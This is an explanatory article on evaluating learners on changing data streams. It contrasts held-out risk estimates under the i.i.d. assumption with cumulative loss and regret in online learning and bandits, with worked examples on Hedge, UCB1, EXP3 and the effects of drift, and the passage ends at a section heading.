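# Empirical risk, regret and cumulative reward as evaluation metrics for non-stationary data streams

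## What does empirical risk minimisation assume, and what does a changing stream break?

An evaluation metric turns a method's performance into a number so that people can compare methods. Most published numbers come from a held-out test, in which a developer fits a model to some of the data, freezes it, and counts its mistakes on data not used for fitting. This procedure suits problems where future data resemble past data. It suits spam filtering less well, because messages arrive continuously and spammers change their wording to get past the filter, so last year's mail is a poor sample of next year's. For such problems, the neighbouring field of online learning scores a method on its losses or rewards while it is still learning. The score may be a total (cumulative loss or cumulative reward) or regret, the difference between the method's total loss and that of a reference strategy. Held-out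 tests and running totals can rank the same two methods in opposite orders because of the assumptions behind the held-out test.

A stream is a sequence of data items that arrive one at a time. In each round, an input arrives, the method makes a prediction, the right answer arrives, and the method may then update itself. A predictor is a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, while a learner is the procedure that produces predictors and may replace one with another. For example, a spam filter's current settings are a predictor, and the filter together with its nightly update is a learner. A stream is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and non-stationary otherwise.

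### Risk, and how to estimate it

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, starts with the problem of predicting, from a student's average homework mark out of 100, whether the student will pass the final exam. A predictor can be as simple as a cut-off, such as predicting a pass for any mark above 55. Scoring it requires a loss, a number for how bad each mistake is. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Other problems need different losses. In Seldin's fire-alarm example, a missed fire costs 3,000,000 Danish kroner for the lost house, and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for calling out the fire brigade.

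The quantity a developer cares about is the predictor's risk, its expected loss on data from a given distribution:

$$L(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h(X), Y)]$$

Here $h$ is the predictor, $X$ an input, $Y$ the right answer and $\ell$ the loss, and the expectation runs over the distribution that generates the pairs $(X, Y)$. Nobody gets to see that distribution. What the developer has is a training set of $n$ pairs, and from it an average, the empirical risk:

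$$\hat{L}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(X_i), Y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the candidate predictor with the lowest value of this average. In the exam example, the candidates are the 101 whole-number cut-offs from 0 to 100. ERM counts how many of last year's students each cut-off would have misjudged and chooses the one with the fewest. Training a neural network does roughly the same thing over a set of candidates far too large to list.

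The chosen predictor's training loss makes it look better than it is. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition on the strength of one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky and be chosen. The developer therefore uses a held-out test, setting some items aside before the choice and afterwards computing the chosen predictor's average loss on those items alone.

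### What the assumptions buy

Empirical risk minimisation makes two assumptions, which Seldin states outright. The examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and new data come from the same distribution as the examples.

The risk $L(h)$ is a single number because the data distribution is fixed. If the distribution changes over time, a predictor's risk has to be stated for a particular time. A fixed distribution also gives ERM a target to converge to. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) notes that, as the training set grows, the ERM predictor converges almost surely to the candidate with the lowest risk.

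A test score carries over to future data because both come from the same source. Seldin argues that if a test item and a future item are drawn from the same distribution, and neither influenced the choice of predictor, swapping them would change nothing on average. The held-out average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk. As an example of a mismatch, he describes a language model that learns from the *Wall Street Journal* and is then used on Twitter, where accuracy can drop dramatically even though both are in English.

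Independence governs how far the estimate may stray. Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ be the losses of a frozen predictor on $n$ test items, each between 0 and 1, with average $\bar{Z}$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance of a large miss:

$$P\big(|\bar{Z} - L(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The proof uses independence to factor an expected value. It takes the amount by which the sum of the $n$ losses exceeds its expected value, multiplies this by a constant $\lambda$, and raises $e$ to that power, which gives a product with one factor per item. If the items are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values, each of which is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The probability that the average loss exceeds its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more is then at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n \varepsilon}$.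 Setting $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ minimises this bound, giving $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and doubling it covers deviations in the other direction.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a 95% interval of $\pm\sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$, or about $\pm 1.358/\sqrt{n}$. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the second form. With 10,000 test items, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0136, so if a predictor gets 92% of them right, the interval for its true accuracy is 92% plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. Intervals computed this way miss the true accuracy at most one time in twenty. Their width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many items. They are also conservative, because they use only the range of the losses.

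*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states in its version of the theorem that the test items must be i.i.d. draws from the training distribution and independent of the training set. A developer who picks the best of $M$ predictors by their scores on the same test items partly violates the last condition. To account for this, $\ln(2/\delta)$ in the two-sided bound becomes $\ln(2M/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 items, the margin of error widens only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

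The held-out test is therefore very reliable when its i.i.d. assumption holds, but that assumption is questionable. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, grant that it has served the field well but call it "neither testable nor believed to be true in practice". Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, describe the working habit that goes with it as "train once and hope it still works later".

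### What drift breaks

Drift is change over time in the distribution of the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review of more than 130 publications, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) write drift as $P_t(X, y) \neq P_{t+1}(X, y)$. They factor the distribution into $P_t(X)$, how often each input occurs, and $P_t(y \mid X)$, how likely each output is for that input. Either or both can change. Any such change violates the assumption that the data are identically distributed, but the damage varies widely.

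If next year's students do more homework and their marks bunch between 70 and 90, but a mark of 60 still means what it did before, only the distribution of inputs has changed. This is called virtual drift or covariate shift. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example that what a car is does not depend on the weather. The ideal predictor stays the same under such drift, but the risk of an imperfect one can change substantially, because risk is an average weighted by how often each input occurs. Suppose a predictor is right on 95% of common inputs and 60% of rare ones. When common inputs are nine times as frequent as rare ones, its accuracy is 91.5%. When the two are equally frequent, its accuracy is 77.5%.

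The effect of drift also depends on where the inputs move. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates "zoom-in" drift, in which the stream concentrates on part of the range that the learner already knows, from "expansionary" drift into regions it has never seen. After expansionary drift, the old test set provides no evidence about the new inputs. After zoom-in drift, the predictor may do better than before if the stream concentrates on inputs that are easy to predict.

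Now suppose the examiners set a harder exam, so that a homework mark of 60, which used to go with a pass, goes with a fail. This change in the relation between input and output is called real drift. A predictor that was perfect before the change is wrong afterwards on every input whose answer has flipped. Real drift is also harder to notice, because the homework marks can look the same as before. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that detecting it typically takes labelled data, meaning inputs together with their right answers.

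The pace of a drift also matters. The same framework defines a drift's width as the distance between its start and end in the stream, so an abrupt drift has width zero. Between abrupt changes the data may well be i.i.d., which stream learning normally assumes, according to *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025). The Hoeffding interval then holds within each stretch but not across a change. In a gradual drift, items from the old and new distributions arrive mixed, with the new ones taking over, so a test set from the transition reflects a temporary mixture. In an incremental drift, the distribution changes slightly in every round, so even a fresh test set is slightly out of date.

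The literature disagrees on whether recurring change, in which an old distribution returns, counts as drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) counts the change of seasons as recurring drift. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, reserve the word drift for unforeseeable change, so they treat hot summers and cold winters as a normal part of the data. The definition hardly matters for ERM, because a predictor without access to the date has the same difficulty either way. De Silva and colleagues give an example in which the output is 1 with probability 0.2 in odd rounds and 0.8 in even rounds. The two outputs are equally common overall, so no predictor that ignores time can beat a coin flip, while one that answered 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds would err only 20% of the time. They also prove that there are streams on which ERM without time as an input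 does no better than chance, judged by its expected loss over all future rounds (their "prospective risk"). On the alternating stream, a shuffled held-out test would correctly measure a 50% error rate for a predictor that ignores time, this year and next. The problem there is the predictor ERM learns, not the accuracy of the score.

Observations can be dependent even when their distribution does not change. Read and Žliobaitė describe temporal dependence, in which one observation carries information about another, as a warm day does about the day after. This dependence widens the error bar on the average loss. In the extreme case, a single coin flip decides all 10,000 test items, so the average is 0 or 1 and never approaches one half, however many copies we add. Ten thousand sensor readings from one hot week are a milder case. Seldin warns that with dependent data the empirical loss may converge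 to the risk more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or not at all.

*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) argues, with a supporting lemma, that drift itself implies dependence, whereas De Silva and colleagues classify their alternating stream as independent but not identically distributed. Both can be right. Rounds can be independent given a schedule of changes fixed in advance, but if nobody knows when a change will come, the rounds are dependent because the latest ones are evidence about whether it has come. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) argue in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that stationarity is the wrong basis for defining drift in dependent data.

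How much accuracy a model loses when the stream changes depends heavily on the task. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) used 37,921 portraits from American high-school yearbooks, dated 1905 to 2013, and trained image classifiers to tell male from female sitters using only pictures up to a cut-off year. The best convolutional networks, which pick out local visual patterns, scored about 92.8% on held-out portraits from the last training period but averaged about 79.0% on later years. The drop is about ten times the 1.4 points that a Hoeffding interval on 10,000 items would allow, because the interval covers only sampling error.

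The models' ranking on held-out data was also a poor guide to how much accuracy they would lose over time. A small network with no built-in assumptions about image structure lost only 7.1 points, about half as many as the convolutional networks. But it started at 69.3%, so its accuracy over the later years as a whole was still lower than theirs. The curves crossed only at the widest gaps in time, where every model was close to guessing. In the same study, most kinds of model lost only about 3 points on a 100-point scale when classifying scientific abstracts by subject.

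When a shift breaks the assumption, the guarantee no longer holds, but the error may rise or fall. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) tested frozen forecasting models on data including road-traffic records, and the models kept or improved their accuracy in 7 of 9 combinations of dataset and shift. The size of a shift did not predict the harm. The shifts with the highest severity scores were to off-peak hours, where the models became more accurate, presumably because quiet roads are easier to predict. In the San Diego traffic data, the worst failure over time came with the shift to weekends, which had the lowest severity score of the three shifts tested there.

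### A thousand rounds

A stream of 1,000 rounds, each calling for a yes or no answer, shows the failure in an extreme form. Rule A is right in every round up to 600, and rule B, which always gives the opposite answer, is right in every round after that. The relation between input and output therefore drifts abruptly at round 601, though the distribution of inputs may stay the same throughout.

A frozen learner uses rule A in every round, so it makes no mistakes in the first 600 rounds and 400 in the rest. A tracking learner starts with A and then uses whichever rule was right in the previous round. Its only mistake is in round 601, when it is still using A.

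Suppose a developer treats the 1,000 rounds as an ordinary dataset. She shuffles them, puts 800 in a training set and 200 in a test set, and runs ERM with A and B as the two candidates. About 480 of the training items come from the first 600 rounds and about 320 from the later ones, so A's empirical risk is about 40%, B's is about 60%, and ERM picks A. No shuffle can give B the lower empirical risk, because even if all 200 test items came from the first 600 rounds, the training set would still hold 400 items in favour of each rule, and A and B would tie.

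A gets about 120 of the 200 test items right, so the developer reports an accuracy of 60%. Her procedure is correct. A shuffled split amounts to sampling without replacement, for which Seldin gives a version of Hoeffding's inequality with the same bound. With 200 items, the estimate is within 9.6 points of A's accuracy over the pool of 1,000 rounds at 95% confidence, and that accuracy is indeed 60%. But Read and Žliobaitė observe that shuffling a time series removes its trend and leaves an i.i.d. sequence, from which a learner can get averages but not the direction of change. The developer has made the i.i.d. assumption true of her shuffled data by discarding the order. In the pool, A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, but these probabilities held in no round of the actual stream.

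Seldin gives the common advice to shuffle data before splitting it, except when the order carries information worth keeping. With a dated series of product reviews, for example, he would train on the earlier reviews and validate on the later ones.

Even if she had rerun ERM after every round on all the data so far, it would have kept choosing A through round 1,200. By round 600, A had 600 correct answers and B had none, so B needed another 600 rounds to catch up.

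*Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) reports an experiment of nearly this design. One new point arrived per round from one of two clusters, each holding one class, and the classes swapped labels every 500 rounds. A learner that always used the best predictor on all past data learned the original labelling and failed completely on the swapped one. In a second version, the two tasks conflicted only in part, and the same learner slowly settled on a fixed predictor that beat chance on both. A and B contradict each other in every round, so no fixed predictor can beat chance on both. If B stays in force after round 1,000, the rule that scored 60% on the held-out test is wrong in every later round, while the rule that would have scored 40% is always right.

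## What do regret and cumulative reward measure, and why do online learning and bandits use them?

The tracking learner made only one mistake on the thousand-round stream, but a held-out test would not measure this because it evaluates a frozen predictor. Freezing the tracking learner at any moment leaves only rule A or rule B. To score a learner that keeps changing its predictor, we have to add up its losses while it runs.

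### The online protocol

In online learning, the learner must commit to a prediction or an action before it suffers a loss and receives feedback, and it can update itself only afterwards. Each round is therefore a new test. Seldin contrasts this with batch learning, which "ships the result of the analysis into the world" and takes in no new information afterwards.

Let $\ell_t(a)$ be the loss of choice $a$ in round $t$, and let $a_t$ be the learner's choice in that round. The learner's cumulative loss after $T$ rounds is $C_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t)$. In problems framed in terms of earnings, cumulative reward is the sum of the learner's rewards. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a reward can be defined as one minus the loss, so the cumulative reward is $T - C_T$, which carries the same information as $C_T$.

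A total on its own is hard to read. A learner that makes 3,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds may be excellent on a noisy stream and terrible on an easy one. Online learning therefore subtracts the total of a reference strategy, the comparator. In the simplest case, the comparator is the single choice that would have done best over the whole stream if the learner had made it in every round. The difference is the static regret:

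$$R_T = C_T - \min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a)$$

With rewards, regret is the comparator's total minus the learner's. The best fixed choice is known only after the stream ends, but the learner doesn't need to know it because the comparator serves only to evaluate the learner. A learner that changes its choice at the right moments can beat the comparator, which makes its regret negative.

### Why regret needs no distribution

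Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, arrives at this definition through a guessing game. In each round, an opponent secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. If the opponent draws the numbers independently from one distribution, the best guess is the mean, and its expected loss per round is the variance $\sigma^2$. A sensible score over $T$ rounds is then the player's expected total loss minus $\sigma^2 T$. But $\sigma^2 T$ is also the expected total loss of the best single guess, and any list of numbers has a best single guess, even if no distribution generated it. Regret is therefore defined without a distribution, as the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best single guess for the numbers the opponent picked.

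Risk, by contrast, is a predictor's expected loss over a distribution, so it is undefined without one. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi replaces it with "sequential risk", the learner's average loss over the particular sequence it sees.

A player can do well in the guessing game by guessing 0.5 first and then the average of all the numbers so far. Orabona proves that this strategy's regret is at most $4 + 4\ln T$ on every possible sequence, which is about 41 for 10,000 rounds. The proof uses the fact that the average moves by at most $1/t$ in round $t$, so the player's guess is always close to the one that would have been best with the new number included. It does not assume that future numbers resemble past ones.

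A learner is said to have "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its regret per round shrinks to zero or below. This is a relative standard. If the numbers alternate between 0 and 1, the best single guess is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 in every round. The averaging player also ends up with a loss of about 0.25 per round, so it has almost no regret, although a player who noticed the pattern would have no loss.

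### Hedge, step by step

Much of the theory concerns a learner that chooses among $N$ sources of advice, called experts, which may be people, models or fixed rules. In each round, the learner follows one expert and then sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1.

The obvious strategy is to follow the leader, the expert with the smallest total loss so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) shows that this strategy's regret is limited by the number of times the lead changes, which is small on easy streams but can be very large on others. Suppose one expert's losses are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round onwards, the current leader always loses 1, so the strategy loses nearly $T$ in total, while each expert loses about $T/2$.

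If a learner's choices are predictable, an opponent can force high regret no matter how the learner uses past losses. Orabona describes an opponent that gives a loss of 1 to whichever of two experts the learner picks and 0 to the other. Over $T$ rounds, the learner loses $T$ and the better expert loses at most $T/2$, so the regret is at least $T/2$. The learner can avoid this by choosing at random, provided the opponent must fix each round's losses before the draw.

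Hedge is the standard algorithm of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Start every expert's total loss at zero.
2. In round $t$, give expert $i$ the probability $p_{t,i} = e^{-\eta C_{t-1,i}} / \sum_j e^{-\eta C_{t-1,j}}$, where $C_{t-1,i}$ is that expert's total loss so far.
3. Draw an expert with these probabilities and follow its advice.
4. Observe every expert's loss, add it to that expert's total, and go to the next round.

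The learning rate $\eta$ sets how fast the probabilities respond to losses. With $\eta = 0.043$, an expert whose cumulative loss is 30 higher than another's has 3.6 times less probability, and one whose loss is 300 higher has about 390,000 times less. An infinite learning rate would turn Hedge into follow-the-leader.

The regret bound comes from tracking one quantity, $W_t = \sum_i e^{-\eta C_{t,i}}$, which starts at $N$ and falls as the experts accumulate losses. From one round to the next, $W_t$ shrinks by a factor equal to the average of $e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}$ under Hedge's probabilities. The inequality that gave the factor $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality applies here too. It shows that the shrinking factor is at most $e^{-\eta m_t + \eta^2/8}$, where $m_t$ is Hedge's expected loss in that round. Multiplying over all rounds, with $M_T$ for Hedge's expected total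 loss, gives

$$W_T \le N e^{-\eta M_T + \eta^2 T/8}$$

On the other side, $W_T$ is at least as large as the best expert's own term, $e^{-\eta C^*}$, where $C^*$ is the best expert's total loss. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

$$M_T - C^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large, because Hedge is slow to leave bad experts. A large $\eta$ makes the second term large, because Hedge overreacts to recent losses. The sum is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and the bound becomes

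$$M_T - C^* \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this tuning and bound to Freund and Schapire, who introduced Hedge. For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is 0.043 and the bound is about 107 units of loss, or roughly one extra mistake per hundred rounds. With 1,000 experts, the bound rises only to 186, because it depends on the logarithm of $N$. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on regret per round.

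No algorithm can improve much on this in the worst case. Seldin gives the standard argument, in which every expert's loss in every round is a fair coin flip. Any learner then expects to lose $T/2$, but the luckiest expert loses less. The gap approaches $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$ as the numbers of rounds and experts grow. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, it is about 77. This regret comes entirely from the best expert's luck, since there was nothing to learn. Theorists therefore usually work with pseudo-regret for data drawn from fixed distributions. It compares the learner with the choice that is best in expectation, so it is zero in this example.

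According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), the bound holds for every sequence of bounded losses but is often pessimistic, and follow-the-leader may have constant regret in easier cases. The tuning above also requires knowing $T$ in advance. A version whose learning rate falls over time doesn't need $T$ and guarantees regret of at most $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ after any number of rounds $T$, or 152 in the example.

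### Bandits and the cost of exploring

In many problems, the learner sees only the result of the action it took. A doctor sees how a patient responds to the treatment given, but not how the patient would have responded to another. These are called bandit problems, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and the available actions are called arms. The learner has to explore, which means trying arms to find out how much reward they give, but each time it pulls an inferior arm, it gives up reward it could have earned by exploiting the best one.

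If each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, the pseudo-regret has a simple form. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm $a$, and let $N_T(a)$ be the number of times the learner pulls arm $a$ in $T$ rounds. Then

$$\bar{R}_T = \sum_{a} \Delta(a)\,\mathbb{E}[N_T(a)]$$

A bandit has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise. A learner that does not know which arm is better tries each 500 times. Each pull of the worse arm gives 0.1 less reward in expectation than a pull of the better one, so the learner loses 50 units of expected reward over the trial. By the end, the better arm has the higher average with a probability of more than 99.9%, so the learner's final choice is almost certainly correct, but that does not recover the reward lost during the trial.

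How long to explore depends on what the learner is scored on. Suppose it has 10,000 rounds, tries both arms equally often, and then uses the arm with the higher average for the rest. A normal approximation gives these values:

| Trials per arm | Cost of exploring | Chance of choosing the worse arm | Expected regret over 10,000 rounds | Expected shortfall of the final choice, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
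| 100 | 10 | 7.7% | 85 | 0.0077 |
| 250 | 25 | 1.2% | 36 | 0.0012 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.07% | 51 | 0.00007 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0003% | 100 | 0.0000003 |

Of the four plans, 250 trials per arm is best over the whole run. If only the final choice counts, the plans with more trials per arm do better, so 1,000 trials per arm is best, although it has the largest total regret.

As the gap $\Delta$ between two arms shrinks, regret grows as $1/\Delta$, because the number of trials needed to tell the arms apart grows as $1/\Delta^2$ while the regret from each trial falls only in proportion to $\Delta$. Using Hoeffding's inequality, Seldin derives a trial length of $4\ln(T\Delta^2)/\Delta^2$ rounds, which in this example gives about 920 pulls of each arm and guarantees a regret of at most 112. That is far more exploration than the table indicates is needed, because Hoeffding's inequality overstates the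 chance of error.

This plan also requires knowing the gap and the number of rounds, which the algorithm UCB1 does not need. In round $t$, UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest sum of its average reward and a bonus, $\sqrt{3 \ln t / 2n}$, where $n$ is the number of times it has pulled that arm. The bonus is large for arms with few pulls, so the algorithm returns to them until the evidence against them is strong. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$, though the constants matter. With the two arms above, Seldin's bound is about 553 for 10,000 rounds, which is worse than the 500 a learner would lose by choosing arms at random. At a million rounds, the bound is about 830, while random choice loses 50,000.

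Bandit algorithms can also work without fixed distributions. EXP3 runs Hedge on estimated losses. The estimate for the chosen arm is its loss divided by the probability of choosing it, and the estimate for every other arm is zero. An arm with probability 0.2 and a loss of 0.5 gets an estimate of 2.5 one time in five and zero otherwise, which averages to the true 0.5. The estimates are correct on average, but their noise raises the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ arms. Using the same looser inequality for both algorithms, Seldin bounds the regret over 10,000 rounds by 215 when the learner sees all 10 losses in each round and by 679 when it sees one.

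### Judging only the final choice

The last column of the table is the simple regret, the gap in average reward between the best arm and the arm the learner recommends after exploring. Like a held-out test, it evaluates only the final choice, so it excludes any reward lost while exploring. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) notes that an algorithm designed to minimize simple regret can explore freely, which is why researchers also call such problems "pure exploration".

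Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use two kinds of trial to show when cumulative regret is a suitable measure. It suits a trial for a severe disease because the patients in the trial are the people who need curing, so each wrong treatment counts. It doesn't suit a cosmetics company testing skin cream formulas before selling one, because the company's concern is the quality of the cream it sells, and regret during the test phase is irrelevant.

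The two goals conflict mathematically. With at least three arms that pay 1 or 0, all with different probabilities and none certain to pay, Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smaller a learner's guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger its simple regret must be for some ordering of the arms. If the guarantee grows as $\varepsilon(n)$ over $n$ rounds, the expected simple regret is at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

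where $\Delta$ is now the smallest gap between the best arm and any other, and $D$ is a constant. A good learner of the UCB kind has $\varepsilon(n) = \ln n$, so its simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of $n$. If the learner simply pulls all arms equally often, its simple regret shrinks exponentially.

The proof uses the fact that the best arm sometimes gives no reward in its early pulls and so looks exactly like the worst. A learner that tries to keep its cumulative regret low soon stops pulling such an arm and may never correct the mistake, while one that keeps pulling every arm eventually does. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes from this result that the two scores call for different algorithms. The conflict concerns long runs, however. For small and moderate $n$, Bubeck and colleagues found in theory and in simulations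 that strategies designed for low cumulative regret can also make the better final recommendation.

The same distinction applies in reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next. For example, *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) defines its online setting as one where performance throughout exploration matters as well as the final policy (the rule for choosing actions that the algorithm outputs).

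### From low regret to low risk

Cumulative regret is also related to the quality of a final choice. Suppose a bandit learner finishes its $n$ rounds, picks one of them at random, and recommends the arm it pulled in that round. As Bubeck and colleagues point out, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by $n$. In the example with 500 trials of each arm, this gives 50/1,000, or 0.05. Recommending the arm with the higher average is far better, so the random pick only shows the minimum the learner can achieve.

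The same trick turns any online learner into a method for producing a single predictor, and its name is online-to-batch conversion. Suppose the items $Z_1, \dots, Z_T$ are i.i.d., and let $h_t$ be the predictor that the learner uses in round $t$. The learner built $h_t$ from the first $t-1$ items only, so $Z_t$ is a fresh test item for it. The expected loss of $h_t$ on $Z_t$, given the past, is therefore its risk $L(h_t)$. Averaging over the rounds gives

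$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(h_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(h_t, Z_t)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the learner's expected loss per round. By the definition of regret, this equals the expected loss per round of the best candidate in hindsight plus $\mathbb{E}[R_T]/T$. Let $h^*$ be the candidate with the lowest risk. The best candidate in hindsight does at least as well on the stream as $h^*$, whose expected loss per round is $L(h^*)$. Hence

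$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L(h_t)\Big] \le L(h^*) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{T}$$

A developer who needs a single predictor can pick one of the $h_t$ at random, and its expected risk is the left-hand side. If the loss is convex in the predictor's parameters, as squared error is for a linear model, she can instead average the parameters of all the $h_t$, and the resulting predictor's risk is no higher than the average risk of the $h_t$.

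For Hedge with 10 candidate predictors and 10,000 i.i.d. items, the regret bound of 107 implies an expected risk within 0.011 of the best candidate's. A bound that holds with 95% probability needs a further allowance for chance. With that allowance, Orabona's theorems bound Hedge's average risk to within 0.065 of the best, and the risk of the predictor that ERM picks from the same 10 candidates to within 0.069. He concludes that there is "nothing special about ERM" compared with the online approach. On i.i.d. data, a learner with low regret also yields a predictor that should do well on a held-out test.

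Under drift, the argument fails at its first step, because the loss on $Z_t$ estimates the risk of $h_t$ only at time $t$. The tracking learner was almost perfect, but it used rule A in 601 of the 1,000 rounds, so the conversion, which draws one of its predictors at random, returns rule A about 60% of the time. If rule B stays in force after round 1,000, the drawn predictor has an expected error rate of about 60%.

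### Regret ranks learners by cumulative loss

Take any two learners, P and Q, on the same fixed stream. The comparator's total depends on the stream and the set of allowed choices, and is the same number for both. It cancels when we subtract one regret from the other:

$$R_T(P) - R_T(Q) = C_T(P) - C_T(Q)$$

The learner with the lower regret is therefore always the one with the lower cumulative loss. On the thousand-round stream, the best fixed rule is A, which makes 400 mistakes. The frozen learner has a loss of 400 and a regret of 0, and the tracking learner has a loss of 1 and a regret of −399. The tracking learner is ahead by 399 on both measures. Letting the comparator change over time would change both regrets but not the difference between them.

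Cumulative loss or reward can also often be measured when regret cannot. An advertiser can count the clicks on the advertisements she showed, but not the clicks that other advertisements would have received. In bandit problems, researchers can compute regret exactly in simulations, where they know the rewards of every arm, but must otherwise estimate it.

Regret adds a scale, which helps when streams differ in difficulty. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) used it to score language models as online learners. Their main test gave DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model first released in late 2024, sequences of 100 rounds. In each round, the model saw yes-or-no predictions from four experts, made its own, and learned the answer. Each expert had a fixed accuracy unknown to the model. In one condition, the model could also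 write itself a short note after each round. There were 30 sequences of each type.

In one type of sequence, the best expert was right 90 to 100% of the time. In another, the best expert was right only 60 to 70% of the time and the others were close to guessing. With the notes, DeepSeek-V3 had an average regret of 7.6 on the first type and 6.0 on the second. It must have made roughly 13 mistakes in 100 rounds on the first type and 40 on the second, because even the best expert on the second type errs about 35 times. This difference in mistakes mostly reflects the difficulty of the sequences, since the regrets show that the model got similarly close to the best expert on both.

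Regret also lets us compare performance with a guaranteed limit. For four experts and 100 rounds, Hedge's expected regret is at most 8.3 on any sequence. Without notes, DeepSeek-V3's average regret on the sequences with one excellent expert was 13.9, well above that limit and close to the results of simple strategies such as taking a majority vote. The notes helped because the model often used them to tally how often each expert had been right, which is the information Hedge stores in its totals. When the same sequences were framed as weather forecasts, the average regret was 7.7 with notes and 12.7 without. Regret varied widely between sequences, with standard deviations of 6 to 8, so small differences mean little. For instance, on the sequences where even the best expert was weak, notes made almost no difference under the weather framing (8.7 with, 8.5 without).

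The notes did not help every model. Anand and colleagues also tested Qwen-3-14B, a much smaller model, with a note replacing the conversation history as its only memory. Its regret was higher than with the history and no note in five of six comparisons (32.0 against 13.1 in one case) and almost equal in the sixth. Its notes recorded only the latest round, so each new note lost the evidence from earlier rounds.

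Regret can fall below zero in such tests. In a separate experiment with 1,000 rounds, a Bayesian learner reached a regret of −27.9. It combined the experts' votes and could reverse the vote of an expert who was usually wrong, which no single expert in the comparison could do.

### When the two rankings come apart

The equal-ranking identity fails when evaluators divide scores before averaging them over several streams. Simply adding up regrets is harmless, since the comparators' totals still cancel. But evaluators often want to stop one hard stream from dominating the average, so they divide each loss by the comparator's loss on that stream. Here are two learners on two streams of equal length:

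| | Loss on stream 1 | Loss on stream 2 | Total loss | Total regret | Average of loss ÷ best fixed choice's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed choice | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 |
| P | 20 | 1,100 | 1,120 | 110 | 1.55 |
| Q | 40 | 1,060 | 1,100 | 90 | 2.53 |

Q's total loss and total regret are each 20 units lower than P's, but P has the better average ratio. The division makes one unit of loss on the first stream count a hundred times as much as one on the second. If every mistake matters equally on both streams, the totals are the right score. The ratio suits an evaluator who cares how close each learner comes to the best fixed choice on a typical stream.

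The identity also requires both learners to be measured against the same comparator. Suppose a linear model has a cumulative loss of 300 on a stream where the best fixed linear model loses 290, and a neural network loses 200 where the best fixed network loses 150. The linear model has a regret of 10 and the network a regret of 50, even though the network has the lower loss. Regret measured against each method's own best fixed version shows how well the method learned what it could represent, but not which method to use.

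Finally, the stream must be the same whichever learner runs on it. Seldin gives the example of predicting congestion on a network link and then rerouting traffic based on the predictions, which makes them wrong. Two learners that reroute differently create different traffic, so the comparator's loss is no longer the same constant for both and does not cancel.

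## What should a learner be compared with when the best answer keeps changing?

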